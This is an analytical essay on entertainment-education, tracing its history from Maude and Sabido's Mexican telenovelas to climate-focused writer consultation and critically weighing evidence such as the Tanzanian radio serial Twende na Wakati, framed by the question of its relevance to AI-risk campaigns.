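# Entertainment-education from public health to climate campaigns, and whether its conditions hold for AI risk

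## What entertainment-education is and how it reached climate campaigns

Entertainment-education is the deliberate use of entertainment to change what an audience knows, believes or does about a social issue. Most of its practitioners have worked on health and family planning, and most have used serial drama on radio or television, though the field also includes songs, community plays and video games. The practice dates from the late 1960s and differs from older moral storytelling in how it is planned. Practitioners decide in advance what the audience should learn, write or alter a story to teach it, and, in the better cases, check afterwards whether the audience learned it.

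Climate campaigners who approach Hollywood cite public health campaigns as a precedent. Their favourite example is the designated driver, the member of a group who stays sober to drive the others home. American television helped to spread the idea from 1988. The same precedent could serve people who want popular drama to take up AI risk, meaning the risk of catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. But entertainment-education covers several quite different practices, and the success of one is weak evidence that another will work.

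The usual scholarly definition of entertainment-education comes from the communication researchers Arvind Singhal and Everett Rogers. As Kate Folb and Erica Rosenthal report it, the term means purposely designing a media message that both entertains and educates, to raise knowledge, create favourable attitudes, shift social norms and change behaviour. Folb directs Hollywood, Health & Society (HH&S), a University of Southern California programme that advises screenwriters, and Rosenthal led its research for years. They concede that HH&S is not a traditional case under this definition, because it helps with shows that other people have designed. Frank and Falzone (2021), in *Entertainment-Education Behind the Scenes*, define the term more broadly and include this American practice, but note that many American producers dislike the term and prefer "social impact television". The broader definition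 is more useful for climate, because climate campaigners worked mainly in the American way.

### Who controls the script

Suppose a health agency wants middle-aged men to have their blood pressure checked.

It could make a designed drama, a series planned from the start around that goal. The central family might include a father who thinks doctors are for the weak. Over some months his brother has a stroke, his daughter nags him, he walks out of one waiting room, and he finally sits through the test and finds that it takes two minutes. He is a transitional character, one who begins undecided or in the wrong and changes step by step towards the behaviour the campaign promotes. The people with the social goal control the script, or at least agree its lessons with the producers before anyone writes a scene. Miguel Sabido, a Mexican theatre director and television producer, worked this way in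 the 1970s, and the best-known version of the method is named after him.

The agency could also ask the makers of programmes already on the air to insert a message as a line, a scene or a subplot. For example, a detective in a popular police series turns up late because he stopped at the pharmacy to have his blood pressure taken. The agency picks the message, but the show's writers decide whether and how to use it, and can even make it a joke.

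In writer consultation, the agency doesn't even choose the message. A writer on a hospital series might have already decided that a patient will have a stroke, and want to know what the doctor would ask and how quickly the staff would act. An expert answers, and may add that the patient could have had high blood pressure for years without feeling it. The writer can build a scene on that or leave it out.

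Campaigners who design their own drama control its lesson and can develop it over hundreds of episodes, but they have to win viewers first. Folb and Rosenthal describe how HH&S gives up that control to work with shows that millions already watch, accepting that networks will consider ratings before public health. Frank and Falzone treat insertion and consultation together as the American variety, and the two do overlap in practice, since an organisation that answers writers' questions can also suggest stories. The distinction still matters for evidence, because when a campaign places one message in dozens of programmes, researchers can look for its effect in surveys of behaviour, which is mostly not possible for advice on hundreds of unrelated scripts.

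### What viewers take from a character

The theory behind entertainment-education starts with modelling, which is learning a behaviour by watching someone else perform it and seeing what follows. The psychologist Albert Bandura, who did most to develop the idea, divided modelling into four processes in *Social Cognitive Theory of Mass Communication* (2001). A viewer has to notice the behaviour, remember it, be able to act on the memory, and have a reason to do so. The stubborn father's story supports all four. Viewers watch because they care what becomes of him, the brother's stroke makes the test memorable, the clinic scene shows where to go and what the nurse does, and the father's relief afterwards gives them a reason to get tested. The detective's remark in the police series offers much less, although a viewer who already knows where the pharmacy is may not need more.

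Bandura distinguished learning a behaviour from performing it, since people know how to do many things that they never do. Rewards make people more likely to act on what they have learned, and seeing someone else rewarded has much the same effect as being rewarded oneself. People are encouraged by the success of others who resemble them, and they avoid what they have often seen end badly.

They also need self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can carry out a given action. Bandura argued that without it, people have little incentive to act. On this view, a drama that frightens men about strokes but never shows anyone getting tested leaves out the most important part. He extended the idea to groups. The more capable a group thinks it is, the more its members put into a joint effort and the longer they persist when it goes badly. This matters for climate change and AI risk, where one viewer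 acting alone changes almost nothing.

A social norm is a shared belief about what people do, or ought to do, in a situation. Television can affect both kinds of belief. If characters in several series have their blood pressure checked and nobody remarks on it, viewers may conclude that everyone does it. If a wife scolds her husband for skipping the appointment, they see that people disapprove. Bandura thought fiction could have this effect because most people move between the same workplace, streets and friends, so they see little of society directly and fill in the rest from what they watch and read. He also expected media to work indirectly, by leading people into conversations and social circles that then support the change. Sabido counted on this too. According to *Broadcasting Birth Control* (Parry, 2010), a history of how family planning advocates used mass media, he relied on an older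 theory in which a small number of viewers take up a message and pass it on to everyone else.

Identification means taking a character's side and feeling events as that character would. It can be strong. Parry recounts that when a young mother died in childbirth in the Peruvian serial *Simplemente María*, several thousand people in Lima came to the taping of the funeral in mourning clothes. Viewers can also identify with a character the show is mocking. *All in the Family*, a comedy that the producer Norman Lear launched on the American network CBS in 1971, made fun of a bigot named Archie Bunker, but some viewers who shared his prejudices agreed with him. Researchers call this the Archie Bunker effect, and it is a risk for any drama that teaches by bad example.

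Transportation is absorption in the story as a whole, to the point where viewers stop noticing their surroundings. Frank and Falzone credit the psychologist Melanie Green with showing that much of a story's persuasive power comes from it. Transportation is also partly why we might expect people to resist a story less than a speech. People argue back when they know somebody is trying to persuade them, but viewers who want to know whether the father will live are thinking about that instead. They also take in the lesson as something that happened, which is harder to dispute than a claim. In 2008, the communication researcher Emily Moyer-Gusé published a formal model in which transportation, involvement with characters and enjoyment all reduce the urge to argue.

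Some campaigners had realised this earlier by instinct. In February 1971 Fred Jaffe, a senior official at Planned Parenthood, complained in a confidential memorandum that almost every one of the organisation's proposed advertisements was "a direct preachment". He thought good advertising let the audience reach the conclusion by itself. Parry shows that others in the family planning movement drew the same lesson and approached the writers of prime-time fiction. But fiction has this advantage only if viewers don't notice the attempt to persuade them or don't mind it, and in 1972 a great many viewers did mind.

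### From *Maude* to the climate salons

| Year | Event | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | David Poindexter brings network executives together over family planning | Inserted message |
| 1972 | CBS broadcasts the abortion episodes of *Maude* | Inserted message, with some consultation |
| 1977 | Poindexter visits Sabido in Mexico | Designed drama |
| 1988 | Harvard launches the designated-driver campaign | Inserted message |
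| 1989 | The Lears and the Horns found the Environmental Media Association | Mainly inserted message |
| 2000 | The Norman Lear Center opens and launches HH&S | Writer consultation |
| 2011 | HH&S begins its climate work | Writer consultation |
| 2022 | Good Energy publishes its playbook for screenwriters | Writer consultation |

Poindexter was a Methodist minister who got to know Hollywood as a broadcasting official of the National Council of Churches. According to The New York Times obituary *David Poindexter, 89, Who Used Media to Preach Family Planning, Dies* (2018), he took up the issue of overpopulation after watching Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*, on a late-night talk show. In 1970 he became head of communication at the Population Institute, an advocacy group in Washington. The following year he brought together top executives of all three television networks with John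 D. Rockefeller III, Senator Robert Packwood and George H. W. Bush. Parry records that conferences for writers and producers followed, and then a prize fund for the 1972–73 season. It offered $10,000 for the best hour-long programme on the subject, and $5,000 each for the best half-hour programme and the best series episode.

*Maude*, another Lear comedy on CBS, was one of four series to touch on family planning that autumn. In a two-part story, Maude, a 47-year-old grandmother, learns she is pregnant and decides to have an abortion. The Los Angeles chapter of Planned Parenthood advised on the script, so insertion and consultation were mixed from the beginning.

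Accounts of the prize conflict. Rod Parker, a producer of the show, remembered $10,000 for comedies about population control, offered by a different organisation, Zero Population Growth. Parry's version is more likely. It is based on Poindexter's own history of the period and on media scholar Kathryn Montgomery's interviews with people at the Population Institute and CBS, and the Institute's West Coast office had given out $100,000 in such awards by 1977. The $10,000 prize was also for hour-long programmes, which *Maude* was not. Parker may have remembered the larger sum but forgotten the sponsor, although two groups could each have offered a prize.

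It is less clear who thought of the abortion. The Population Institute's *In Memoriam* (2018) credits Poindexter with the suggestion and quotes Lear as saying, "David got Maude pregnant." But when The New York Times interviewed Lear for its obituary of Poindexter, he said that his sitcoms had inspired Poindexter, who then applied the lessons abroad. Parker recalled that the writers began with vasectomies and were not thinking of abortion at all. The evidence supports only the conclusion that Poindexter's meetings, and probably his prize, led the writers to look for a population story, and that Lear and the writers chose which one to tell.

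The Population Institute also places the story six months before *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court decision that legalised abortion across the United States, but the gap was about two months. The Catholic Register's *And then there's Maude's abortion* (2024) dates the two CBS episodes to 14 and 21 November 1972, and the Court ruled on 22 January 1973. Maude's location matters more for entertainment-education. She lives in New York State, which had already legalised abortion, so viewers there could have done what she did, while viewers in much of the country could not.

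*Maude* provoked the kind of resistance that stories are supposed to avoid. CBS had insisted on adding a character who continues an unplanned pregnancy, because federal rules required broadcasters to balance controversial subjects. Catholic organisations demanded equal time and, when they didn't get it, turned to the sponsors. By the rerun in August 1973, every corporate sponsor had pulled its advertisements, and 38 of the network's 200 affiliated stations refused to carry the episodes. About 24,000 letters of objection arrived. CBS estimated that 65 million people saw at least part of the story across its two broadcasts. Lear could withstand the controversy because three of the country's five top-rated shows were his, but an ordinary producer would have had far more to fear.

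Meanwhile, in Mexico, Poindexter found a form that gave campaigners much more control. According to Parry, he visited Sabido in 1977, when Sabido's family planning serial was starting, and he returned after it ended. No one has shown that Sabido learned anything from *Maude*. He named Bandura's theory as an influence, and Bandura later discussed this influence in a lecture that appears as Hollywood, Health & Society's *Everett M. Rogers Award Colloquium 2007*. The documents agree that Poindexter's role was to take the method to other countries. He took Sabido to meet Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, the two men trained staff of Indian state television, and the serial *Hum Log* began in 1984. In Kenya, Poindexter trained government broadcasters himself, and a television serial followed in 1987. Both governments could decide that their own broadcasters would carry such a series, while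 no one in Washington could make that decision for CBS.

American population groups therefore kept to working on other people's scripts. The Los Angeles Times (1990) described the Media Project in Los Angeles, run by an organisation that had grown out of the population movement. Its director said that network officials who used to cut safe sex from scripts were now asking her to help include it.

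By then Jay Winsten of the Harvard School of Public Health had launched the designated-driver campaign. Like Poindexter, he took a message to commercial television, but that doesn't show that he learned from Poindexter. The link from Winsten to environmental campaigning is much firmer. *Jay Winsten and the Designated Driver Campaign* (Koh and Yatsko, 2017) quotes a 1991 New York Times report that the heads of the major television studios and of the networks' entertainment divisions embraced Winsten's concept and created an organisation to promote environmental issues. This was the Environmental Media Association, which was founded by Norman and Lyn Lear and Alan and Cindy Horn, according to *Association marks 20 years of greening Hollywood* (Cohen, 2009). The 1991 report is therefore evidence from the time that people in Hollywood copied Winsten's method of inserting messages into programmes,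 although Norman Lear already knew that a sitcom could carry a message.

HH&S has a more complicated origin. Lear paid for the Norman Lear Center, which opened at the University of Southern California in 2000. The same year, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) looked for an outside body to handle screenwriters' questions, and the new centre won the contract and launched HH&S. Koh and Yatsko describe both the programme and the Environmental Media Association as successors to the designated-driver campaign, and they quote Marty Kaplan, the centre's founding director, calling Winsten "a pioneer". This credit came long afterwards, as did the award for achievement in entertainment-education that Poindexter received in Los Angeles, announced in Hollywood, Health & Society's *David Poindexter Wins 2008 Rogers Award* (2008). The award shows that the field honoured Poindexter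 as a forerunner, but it does not show what anyone borrowed from him in 2000.

Folb and Rosenthal give another reason for the programme's existence. In the late 1990s, so many advocacy groups were lobbying writers that some writers turned to the CDC for accurate information without an agenda, and in 1998 the CDC set up a small unit to answer them. Koh and Yatsko report that the success of Winsten's designated-driver campaign prompted many advocacy groups to open offices in Hollywood. If these were the groups that wore the writers out, the campaign helped bring about HH&S partly by prompting the lobbying that writers had tired of. Neither account makes this connection, which is inferred from dates and motives.

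Around 2011 HH&S itself extended its work to climate change, a growing concern at the CDC and among its other funders. It held salons at the Lears' home, where senior people from the entertainment industry met scientists and campaigners, including the climate scientist James Hansen and Bill McKibben of the campaign group 350.org. Folb and Rosenthal describe the purpose as getting storytellers to work climate change in however and whenever they could, a more active approach than waiting for writers to call with questions. HH&S never studied the impact of any climate storyline it had advised on.

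Lear connects more of these events than any theory does. He produced *Maude*, co-founded the Environmental Media Association, paid for the Lear Center and opened his house for the salons. That helps to explain how climate campaigners got a hearing from people who run studios. The method of designing a drama around transitional characters and months of repetition largely stayed abroad. Good Energy, a nonprofit that advises screenwriters on climate stories, published its playbook in 2022, which also offers guidance that writers may use or ignore. The playbook came more than a decade after the salons, but the timing alone does not prove that they led to it.

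## How a Sabido drama is built

Sabido got the idea for his method partly from the rise in sewing machine sales that accompanied the serial *Simplemente María*. The serial, first shown in Peru in 1969, follows a young woman who leaves the countryside for Lima and works her way out of poverty with a Singer sewing machine. Rogers and Singhal, in *Estrategias de Educación Entretenimiento*, report that Singer's sales rose steeply wherever the serial aired in Latin America, and that more young women signed up for sewing classes. Nobody had planned these effects, and *Reconstructing the Story of 'Simplemente María'* counts entertainment-education itself among them.

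The sales are weaker evidence than they look. *Soap Operas for Social Change to Prevent HIV/AIDS* (Barker and Sabido, 2005) reports that the demand prompted Singer to buy advertising time during the broadcasts, so some later customers may have been responding to the advertisements. Still, Sabido concluded that if a character could sell sewing machines by accident, one designed for the purpose could persuade adults to go to school.

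Sabido had already made four historical telenovelas for Televisa, Mexico's commercial network, and their ratings had convinced him that telenovelas could address serious subjects without losing viewers. A telenovela, unlike an American soap opera, has a planned ending. In 1974 Televisa funded a research team under his direction. His plan kept commercial television's business model. Manufacturers would still pay to reach buyers, and a public service would use the same serial to recruit students or patients.

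### From research to plot

Sabido worked from research to values, then to characters, and only then to a story, whereas most screenwriters start with a plot and then choose the characters.

The research covers the audience, the problem and the services available. In the version that Barker and Sabido teach, researchers find out what people wear, what their houses are made of, who in a family decides how many children to have, and which programmes they already like. They also ask people to name the best reward for someone who has done something really good and the worst punishment for someone who has done something really bad. The writers use the answers, and they also sit in on group discussions to hear how people talk about the subject. Other researchers check whether clinics or classes exist and could take more people.

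The team then writes a moral framework, a short document that sets out the commitments the country has already made in its constitution, laws and United Nations agreements. Representatives of government, religious bodies and community organisations sign it. In his chapter of Frank and Falzone's collection, Sabido calls getting this agreement the most serious problem he has met in 50 years of work. Agreement was easiest to get on adult education, because nobody objected to older people learning to read, and hardest on family planning, especially in countries that Spain had colonised.

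The signatures protect the writers, who can answer a complaint by pointing to official policy. The makers of *Maude* had no such document to show their sponsors. Barker and Sabido add that a serial should reinforce existing values, not create new ones, but their own procedure only partly follows this rule. The team chooses issues where custom departs from official policy, so a government has already endorsed the values, but the audience may not share them.

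The framework provides the goal value, one sentence that the whole serial is meant to support. In Sabido's literacy serial, it was "it is good that adults go back to school". Such a sentence is easy to sign, a character can act on it, and researchers can ask viewers whether they accept it. Later teams have been less strict. The writers of *Ashreat Al Amal*, a Sudanese serial, worked from 21 such sentences, each paired with its opposite, on subjects from safer sex to whether mosquitoes spread HIV.

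The same serial shows how writers build characters from values. Awatif is 30, works in a government office and has six children between the ages of two and nine. Her pregnancies have ruined her health, and she is always late for work. Her husband Hassan, a butcher, is a fatalist who believes that a husband should have the final say. Bahia, a midwife in the same part of the city, has three children, all in school, and her household has two incomes. Much of the plot follows from bringing these three people together. Awatif is the transitional character, and the writers planned for her to end up teaching others about the dangers of having too many children.

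Bahia and Hassan will not change. Sabido wants his positive characters to be consistently admirable and of slightly higher standing than the audience, and his negative ones to be slightly exaggerated, so that nobody mistakes what they stand for. A negative character may regret what he does but keeps doing it. Transitional characters should be most like the viewers, and a serial needs several of them to reach both grandfathers and teenage girls. They have to change slowly and with setbacks. If Awatif stood up to Hassan within a week, viewers would either not believe it or expect their own husbands to give in as quickly.

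The writers reward and punish every character, and each reward or punishment has to follow from what the character does. A truck driver who sleeps with women all along his route can contract HIV, but the writers may not kill him in a road accident, because that would only teach viewers about bad luck. They may have him crash the truck if his fault is drinking.

Sabido gives about 70 per cent of the story to entertainment, in two plots of romance or rags to riches that keep up the ratings. A third plot carries the lesson and takes up the remaining 30 per cent. The first 10 to 20 episodes should teach nothing and only introduce the characters. He estimates that viewers need around 50 episodes to become attached to the characters, and at least 120 to begin making lasting changes in their own behaviour.

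Each episode closes with an epilogue of well under a minute. A narrator, often a famous actor, comments on what has just happened and asks what the characters ought to do next. Once the transitional characters start going to a class or a clinic, the narrator also gives the address of a real one. No one may openly judge the characters outside the epilogue. Sabido insists that the narrator's voice be "always charming and seductive".

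The team records about 30 episodes before the first broadcast and leaves the later ones open to revision. While the serial airs, researchers read viewers' letters, hold more group discussions and ask people arriving at clinics what made them come. They also check whether the audience can tell which characters are supposed to be good.

### Theory and stagecraft

The theories Sabido drew on are of very uneven quality.

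Sabido took the shape of the story from the drama critic Eric Bentley, who described melodrama as a slightly exaggerated world in which good and evil are at war. In ordinary melodrama the audience watches the fight from outside. Sabido added the undecided character between the two sides so that viewers would have someone like themselves in the story. This structure may be an excellent way to write a serial, but it comes from stagecraft, and Bentley was classifying plays and had no experimental evidence.

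Bandura's social learning theory has much better support. Hollywood, Health & Society's *A Conversation* cites his "Bobo doll" studies, in which children copied an adult's treatment of an inflatable doll, as evidence that people learn from a model on a screen as well as from one in the room. Sabido took his rewards and punishments, and his lifelike transitional characters, from Bandura's account of modelling. Smith's *Theory heard 'round the world* reports that Sabido contacted Bandura and showed him episodes of the literacy serial, and that Bandura was "amazed at the ingenuity". But a child imitating what they saw a few minutes ago is very different from an adult enrolling in a class after months of television, so the experiments make Sabido's method plausible without showing how well it works.

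Sabido developed the theory of tone himself. While directing a play at college, he noticed that when the actress Martha Zavaleta shifted the energy in her body, the mood of the scene and the whole play changed. They spent two years working out where an actor could place this energy. Energy behind the eyes made a performance seem intelligent, energy at the base of the neck moved the audience, and energy lower in the body produced terror, ferocity or sexual attraction. Sabido called these tones intellectual, emotional and reptilian. He thought a persuasive drama needed all three tones, and that a director could mix them using lighting, music and faces as well as actors' bodies.

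Sabido later found what looked like a scientific basis for this in the work of Paul MacLean, who divided the human brain into a reptilian layer, an early mammalian layer for emotion and a newer layer for thought. Neuroscientists have since rejected this model, because the brain did not evolve by adding a thinking layer on top of a reptile's brain, and emotion and reasoning do not occupy separate layers. This matters little for the method, since Sabido had worked out his tones before he read MacLean. His advice that people should feel something before anyone tries to teach them is still sensible as a director's advice. Carl Jung's archetypes, which gave Sabido a stock of universal figures such as the mother and the warrior, are also more a help to writers than a finding about audiences.

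His figures of 50 and 120 episodes fall somewhere in between. In a passage that Barker and Sabido reprint, Poindexter credits the figures to careful testing but gives no results. People plausibly need time to grow fond of a character, but the exact numbers seem to come more from experience than from measurement.

### *Ven Conmigo*

*Ven Conmigo* ("Come with Me") was the first serial Sabido built this way. Televisa broadcast 280 half-hour episodes, five a week, in 1975 and 1976. The serial was meant to encourage adults to enrol in the Mexican government's literacy classes.

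The story follows adults in a literacy class, whom Sabido chose to represent the groups the government wanted to reach, such as the elderly, young adults and housewives. One of them is a grandfather who struggles to read the letters his favourite granddaughter sends him. People tell him he is too old to learn, but he keeps at it, graduates, and finally reads the letters in tears. The epilogue to that episode explained how to register, and Barker and Sabido report that 250,000 people then did so. Smith reports that after another episode mentioned a centre giving out free literacy booklets, 25,000 people went there the next day.

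*Ven Conmigo*, a short online summary from the Communication Initiative, reports that the serial of the same name drew higher ratings than Televisa's ordinary telenovelas.

How many people enrolled is less certain, because the published accounts disagree.

| Account | Enrolment | Rise on the year before | Enrolment the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabido, in Frank and Falzone | Over 500,000 | Not given | Not given |
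| The Communication Initiative | Over 800,000 | 63% | About 500,000 (implied) |
| Rogers and Singhal | Nearly 1 million | 63% | About 600,000 (implied) |
| Barker and Sabido | 840,000 | Almost 750% | 99,000 |
| Smith | Not given | Nine times as many | Not given |

The totals differ by a factor of two, with Sabido himself giving the smallest. The larger problem is the year before, for which the accounts imply anything from 99,000 students to about 600,000. *Ven Conmigo* coincided with a very large jump in enrolment if the low figure is right, but a much smaller one if the high figure is. Some authors may have counted new registrations and others all enrolled students, but none of them explains the difference.

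There was also no comparison group, because the serial went out nationally. More classes or more government publicity could account for part of the rise in enrolment. The crowd at the booklet centre is better evidence than any of the annual totals, because it is hard to think of another reason why 25,000 people would turn up the day after an episode mentioned it. But booklet collection and enrolment don't measure how many people learned to read.

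### *Acompáñame* and Mexico's population

Sabido's next serial took on the harder subject of family planning. *Acompáñame* ("Accompany Me"), which ran from August 1977 to April 1978, presented it as a way to create harmony at home. The characters showed women how to bring up contraception with their husbands, which for many viewers was probably more difficult than finding a clinic.

William Ryerson and Negussie Teffera report the serial's results in Frank and Falzone, using figures from the Mexican government's population council. Both worked for the Population Media Center, a nonprofit that makes serials by Sabido's method. More than 560,000 women visited family planning clinics, 33 per cent more than the year before, when visits had fallen by 1 per cent. Contraceptive sales rose by 23 per cent, after a rise of 7 per cent the previous year. More than 2,000 women registered as volunteers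 in the national family planning programme, as characters in the serial had done. The previous year's figures give at least a rough baseline, and the volunteer registrations suggest that some viewers were copying the serial in particular. Rogers and Singhal report almost the same rise in clinic visits but attribute it to the serial together with other factors.

Between 1979 and 1982 Sabido made further telenovelas on responsible parenthood, sex education for teenagers, the position of women and, again, family planning. Admirers make a much larger claim for the telenovelas as a group, that they helped slow Mexico's population growth. Sabido writes that the growth rate fell from 3.7 to 2.4 per cent in five years. Barker and Sabido describe a 34 per cent decline over the decade from 1977 to 1986, about the same drop over twice the time. They add that the United Nations gave Mexico its Population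 Prize in 1986, and they quote Thomas Donnelly, an American aid official then in Mexico, who called the serials "the single most powerful contribution" to this success.

None of this shows that the telenovelas caused the decline. Ryerson and Teffera themselves mention that Mexico had legalised contraception only a few years before *Acompáñame*. Women who already wanted fewer children could now get contraception at clinics that the government ran and promoted, and they might have done so without any serial. Growth rates also depend on deaths, migration and the number of people of childbearing age. Since the whole country got the serials and the new policy at nearly the same time, national statistics cannot separate their effects.

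The rise in clinic visitors was also much smaller than the fall in population growth. Visitors rose by a third to 560,000, or about 140,000 extra women. In a country of more than 60 million people, a fall in growth from 3.7 to 2.4 per cent means roughly 800,000 fewer people added each year. Women who bought contraceptives elsewhere, heard about them from a friend or watched one of the later serials would narrow that gap, but they are very unlikely to have closed it. The telenovelas probably brought some women to clinics sooner than they would have gone, and the rest of the decline needs another explanation. Controlled evaluations of Sabido's method came only in the 1990s, with radio serials in Africa.

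### Where the method breaks down

Poindexter blamed funders for the most common failure, which is introducing the message too early. An executive who has paid for a serial wants to hear the message straight away, but if the subject is taboo, viewers respond with resentment and often outrage. Barker and Sabido advise writers to keep issues out of the early episodes so that nobody takes the programme for a lesson. This advice is hard to reconcile with the position of the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. Its delegates encouraged governments to use entertainment in this way, but they also wanted the public to be told when a drama was promoting something and who was paying.

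Audiences may also side with the wrong character. When the method works, they dislike the characters they are meant to dislike. Smith reports that women in a vegetable market chased away the actor who played the unfaithful truck driver in a Tanzanian serial. Barker and Sabido mention that people in southern Ethiopia renamed a mountain after Ababullo, a strong negative character in a radio drama. They offer this as proof that a well-chosen name is memorable, but it may also mean that listeners admired him, since people do not usually name mountains after men they despise.

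A serial can also create more demand than the services behind it can meet. If enrolment in Mexico really rose from 99,000 to 840,000, the literacy programme had to find places for more than eight times as many students. A viewer who works up the courage to register and finds no class learns that the serial was wrong. This is why Sabido maintains that his model works only in close collaboration with a government that provides the services and a cooperative private sector. He needed a willing broadcaster as much as a willing state. After his patron at Televisa, chief executive Emilio Azcárraga Milmo, died in 1997, the new management turned down three of Sabido's proposals, and he resigned.

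India's *Hum Log* ("We People") had most of the elements Sabido asked for but still ran into trouble. The national broadcaster carried 156 episodes over 17 months in 1984 and 1985. Rogers and Singhal estimated its audience at up to 90 per cent in northern India. The film star Ashok Kumar delivered the epilogues, some of which gave the names and addresses of clinics.

The early episodes promoted family planning so openly that viewers objected, so the makers toned it down in favour of family life more generally. Brown and Singhal (1999), in *Entertainment-Education Media Strategies for Social Change*, write that by the end the serial was teaching the fair treatment of women, family harmony, respect for cultural diversity, family planning and national unity. They judge that it met most of its aims despite certain limitations.

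One of those aims backfired. The writers intended Bhagwanti, the family's long-suffering mother, as a warning about what happens to women who always submit, but many viewers, women included, admired her as an ideal wife and mother. Melodrama may be partly to blame, since its audiences learn to side with whoever suffers patiently, and every insult the writers meant as punishment for her submissiveness made her more sympathetic. The serial's values also conflicted. Bhagwanti kept the peace at home by giving way, so a viewer who admired her had learned the lesson about family harmony and missed the one about equality. A single goal value would have made this confusion less likely.

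Many viewers told researchers they had picked up the attitudes the serial promoted, but people who enjoy a programme tend to say this. Rogers and Singhal thought entertainment-education in general might change the attitudes or behaviour of perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of an audience, and that very few of those people would keep up the change. For a national hit, 1 or 2 per cent could still be several hundred thousand people.

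The clearest response to *Hum Log* came from a much smaller story. A police inspector loses his sight in an explosion while trying to save a child, and in the epilogue Kumar asked viewers to sign eye donation cards. Brown and Singhal report that about 200,000 people signed eye and organ donation cards in the next two weeks, and that one member of a youth club recruited more than 900 donors. Signing a card took a few minutes and didn't require anyone in the family to give up power. A wife who wanted to be treated as an equal had no single step like this to take, and she needed her husband to change as well.

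## What the evidence on designed dramas shows

*Twende na Wakati* ("Let's Go with the Times"), a Tanzanian radio serial about family planning and HIV, first aired in 1993 and uses the good, bad and transitional characters of Sabido's method. In *Effects of an Entertainment-Education Radio Soap Opera on Family Planning*, Rogers, Vaughan and colleagues (1999) report that 64 per cent of married women who listened to the serial and talked about it with their husbands took up family planning, against 19 per cent of other married women.

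That gap of 45 points is poor evidence of the serial's effect. A woman who can discuss a programme about contraception with her husband is already in a marriage where contraception is easier to arrange. People also choose what they listen to. *A Staged Model of Communication Effects* (Vaughan and Rogers, 2000) sorted Tanzanians by how close they had come to using contraception. Among those who had not begun to think about it, 10 per cent listened to the serial, compared with 66 per cent of established users. The serial may have helped some of those users start, but people who already use contraception also have more reason to enjoy a story about it.

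Asking listeners what changed their behaviour doesn't solve the problem. In 1995, 22 per cent of respondents told interviewers that they had adopted family planning because of the serial. Yet over the previous two years, reported use had risen by only 10 percentage points among married women in the broadcast area, and by 7 among sexually active men. These figures could all be right, since some people start using family planning while others stop. More likely, many respondents were being polite, or credited a programme they enjoyed for a decision they would have made anyway.

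A comparison group lets researchers subtract the change that would have happened anyway. They measure people before and after the drama, both in a place that gets it and in a place that doesn't, and use the change in the second place to estimate how the first would have changed without the drama. This works only if both places would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Random assignment makes that much safer to assume. If researchers toss a coin for each village, the villages that get the drama differ from the rest only by chance, even in ways nobody measured, and with enough villages those differences even out.

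### *Twende na Wakati*

Seven of Radio Tanzania's mainland stations carried the serial from 1993. The eighth, in Dodoma, broadcast other programmes until 1995 and then carried the serial too. Researchers surveyed about 2,750 households a year across both areas from 1993 to 1997. GiveWell (2012), an American charity evaluator, points out in its review of the experiment that the researchers did not choose Dodoma at random. They could hold the serial back only there, because it had the only transmitter that broadcast its own programmes for part of the day.

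Vaughan and Rogers give the share of people who said they used family planning:

| Group | 1993 | 1995 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married women, broadcast area | 29% | 39% | 41% |
| Married women, Dodoma (serial from 1995) | 65% | 54% | 70% |
| Sexually active men, broadcast area | 14% | 21% | 23% |
| Sexually active men, Dodoma (serial from 1995) | 29% | 19% | 47% |

Among married women, use rose by 10 points where the serial aired and fell by 11 in Dodoma. The standard estimate of the serial's effect is the difference between these changes, 21 points. But 11 of those points come from the fall in Dodoma, which has no obvious cause. The full estimate is right only if use would also have dropped by 11 points in the broadcast area without the serial, at a time when family planning services were spreading. The estimate would be 10 points if use in Dodoma had stayed level, and lower if it had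 risen with the supply of services.

Clinic records suggest that the fall never happened. Starting in 1990, the researchers collected client numbers from 43 government clinics in the broadcast area and 27 in the Dodoma area, and GiveWell reprints the trends. Before the serial, the monthly number of contraceptive clients at an average clinic grew by 0.7 a month in the broadcast area and 0.5 in Dodoma. From July 1993 to September 1995, growth rose to 1.6 in the broadcast area but only 0.6 in Dodoma. Dodoma's clinics therefore had more contraceptive clients in 1995 than in 1993, which is hard to reconcile with a drop from 65 to 54 per cent among married women. The surveys probably reached a different mix of people in the two years.

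If so, the 1995 figure for Dodoma was too low, and the 16-point rise once the serial aired there is mostly a rebound, since 11 of those points only return use to its 1993 level. The men's figures look even less reliable. Their reported use in Dodoma rose by 28 points in two years, four times the rise the serial had brought among men elsewhere in its first two years.

The clinic data are better evidence for the serial's effect than the surveys. Over the 27 months when only the broadcast area had the serial, the extra growth there added up to roughly 20 more clients a month at each clinic. After September 1995, client numbers levelled off in the broadcast area, while growth in Dodoma doubled to 1.2 a month. Growth sped up in each area when the serial arrived, two years apart. The change in the broadcast area is much larger than chance would normally produce, but the estimate for Dodoma is too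 imprecise to rule out no change.

Several outcomes show no clear effect of the serial. The share of people who could name a method of family planning unprompted rose by 7 points in both the broadcast area and Dodoma, the comparison area. The number of children people considered ideal fell by 0.3 in the broadcast area and by 0.4 in Dodoma, so there is no sign that the serial made people want smaller families. The share of married women who were pregnant fell by 3 points in the broadcast area and rose by 1 in Dodoma, a difference that chance could explain. The age people thought ideal for a woman to marry rose by 0.9 years in the broadcast area and 0.1 in Dodoma, but it hardly changed in Dodoma when the serial later aired there. Approval of family planning rose by 3 points in the broadcast area and fell by 6 in Dodoma, so most of the apparent effect comes from the fall in Dodoma.

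The cleanest survey result is for self-efficacy, measured as the share of people who believed they could determine the size of their own family. That share rose by 11 points in areas that received the serial and by 6 points in Dodoma, which did not. It then rose by 19 points in Dodoma after the serial began there in 1995. Because the share rose in both places during the first period, none of the initial 5-point difference comes from a fall in Dodoma.

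GiveWell called all this weak evidence that the serial had caused the changes, and put aside its work on charities that make such dramas, though it did not rate them negatively. It objected partly that the two areas differed from the start. People in Dodoma were more likely to have electricity and a radio, and 73 per cent had family planning services in their village, against 45 per cent in the other area. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but GiveWell reasonably doubted that they had accounted for every relevant one.

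GiveWell also objected that the study had not controlled for two similar radio programmes, *Zinduka!* and *Afya ya Jamii*, which aired nationally in the same years. This is partly wrong. GiveWell's own notes quote the researchers as saying they included listeners to both programmes in one of their statistical models. People in Dodoma also heard more of this kind of programming than people elsewhere, which should have made the serial's effect look smaller.

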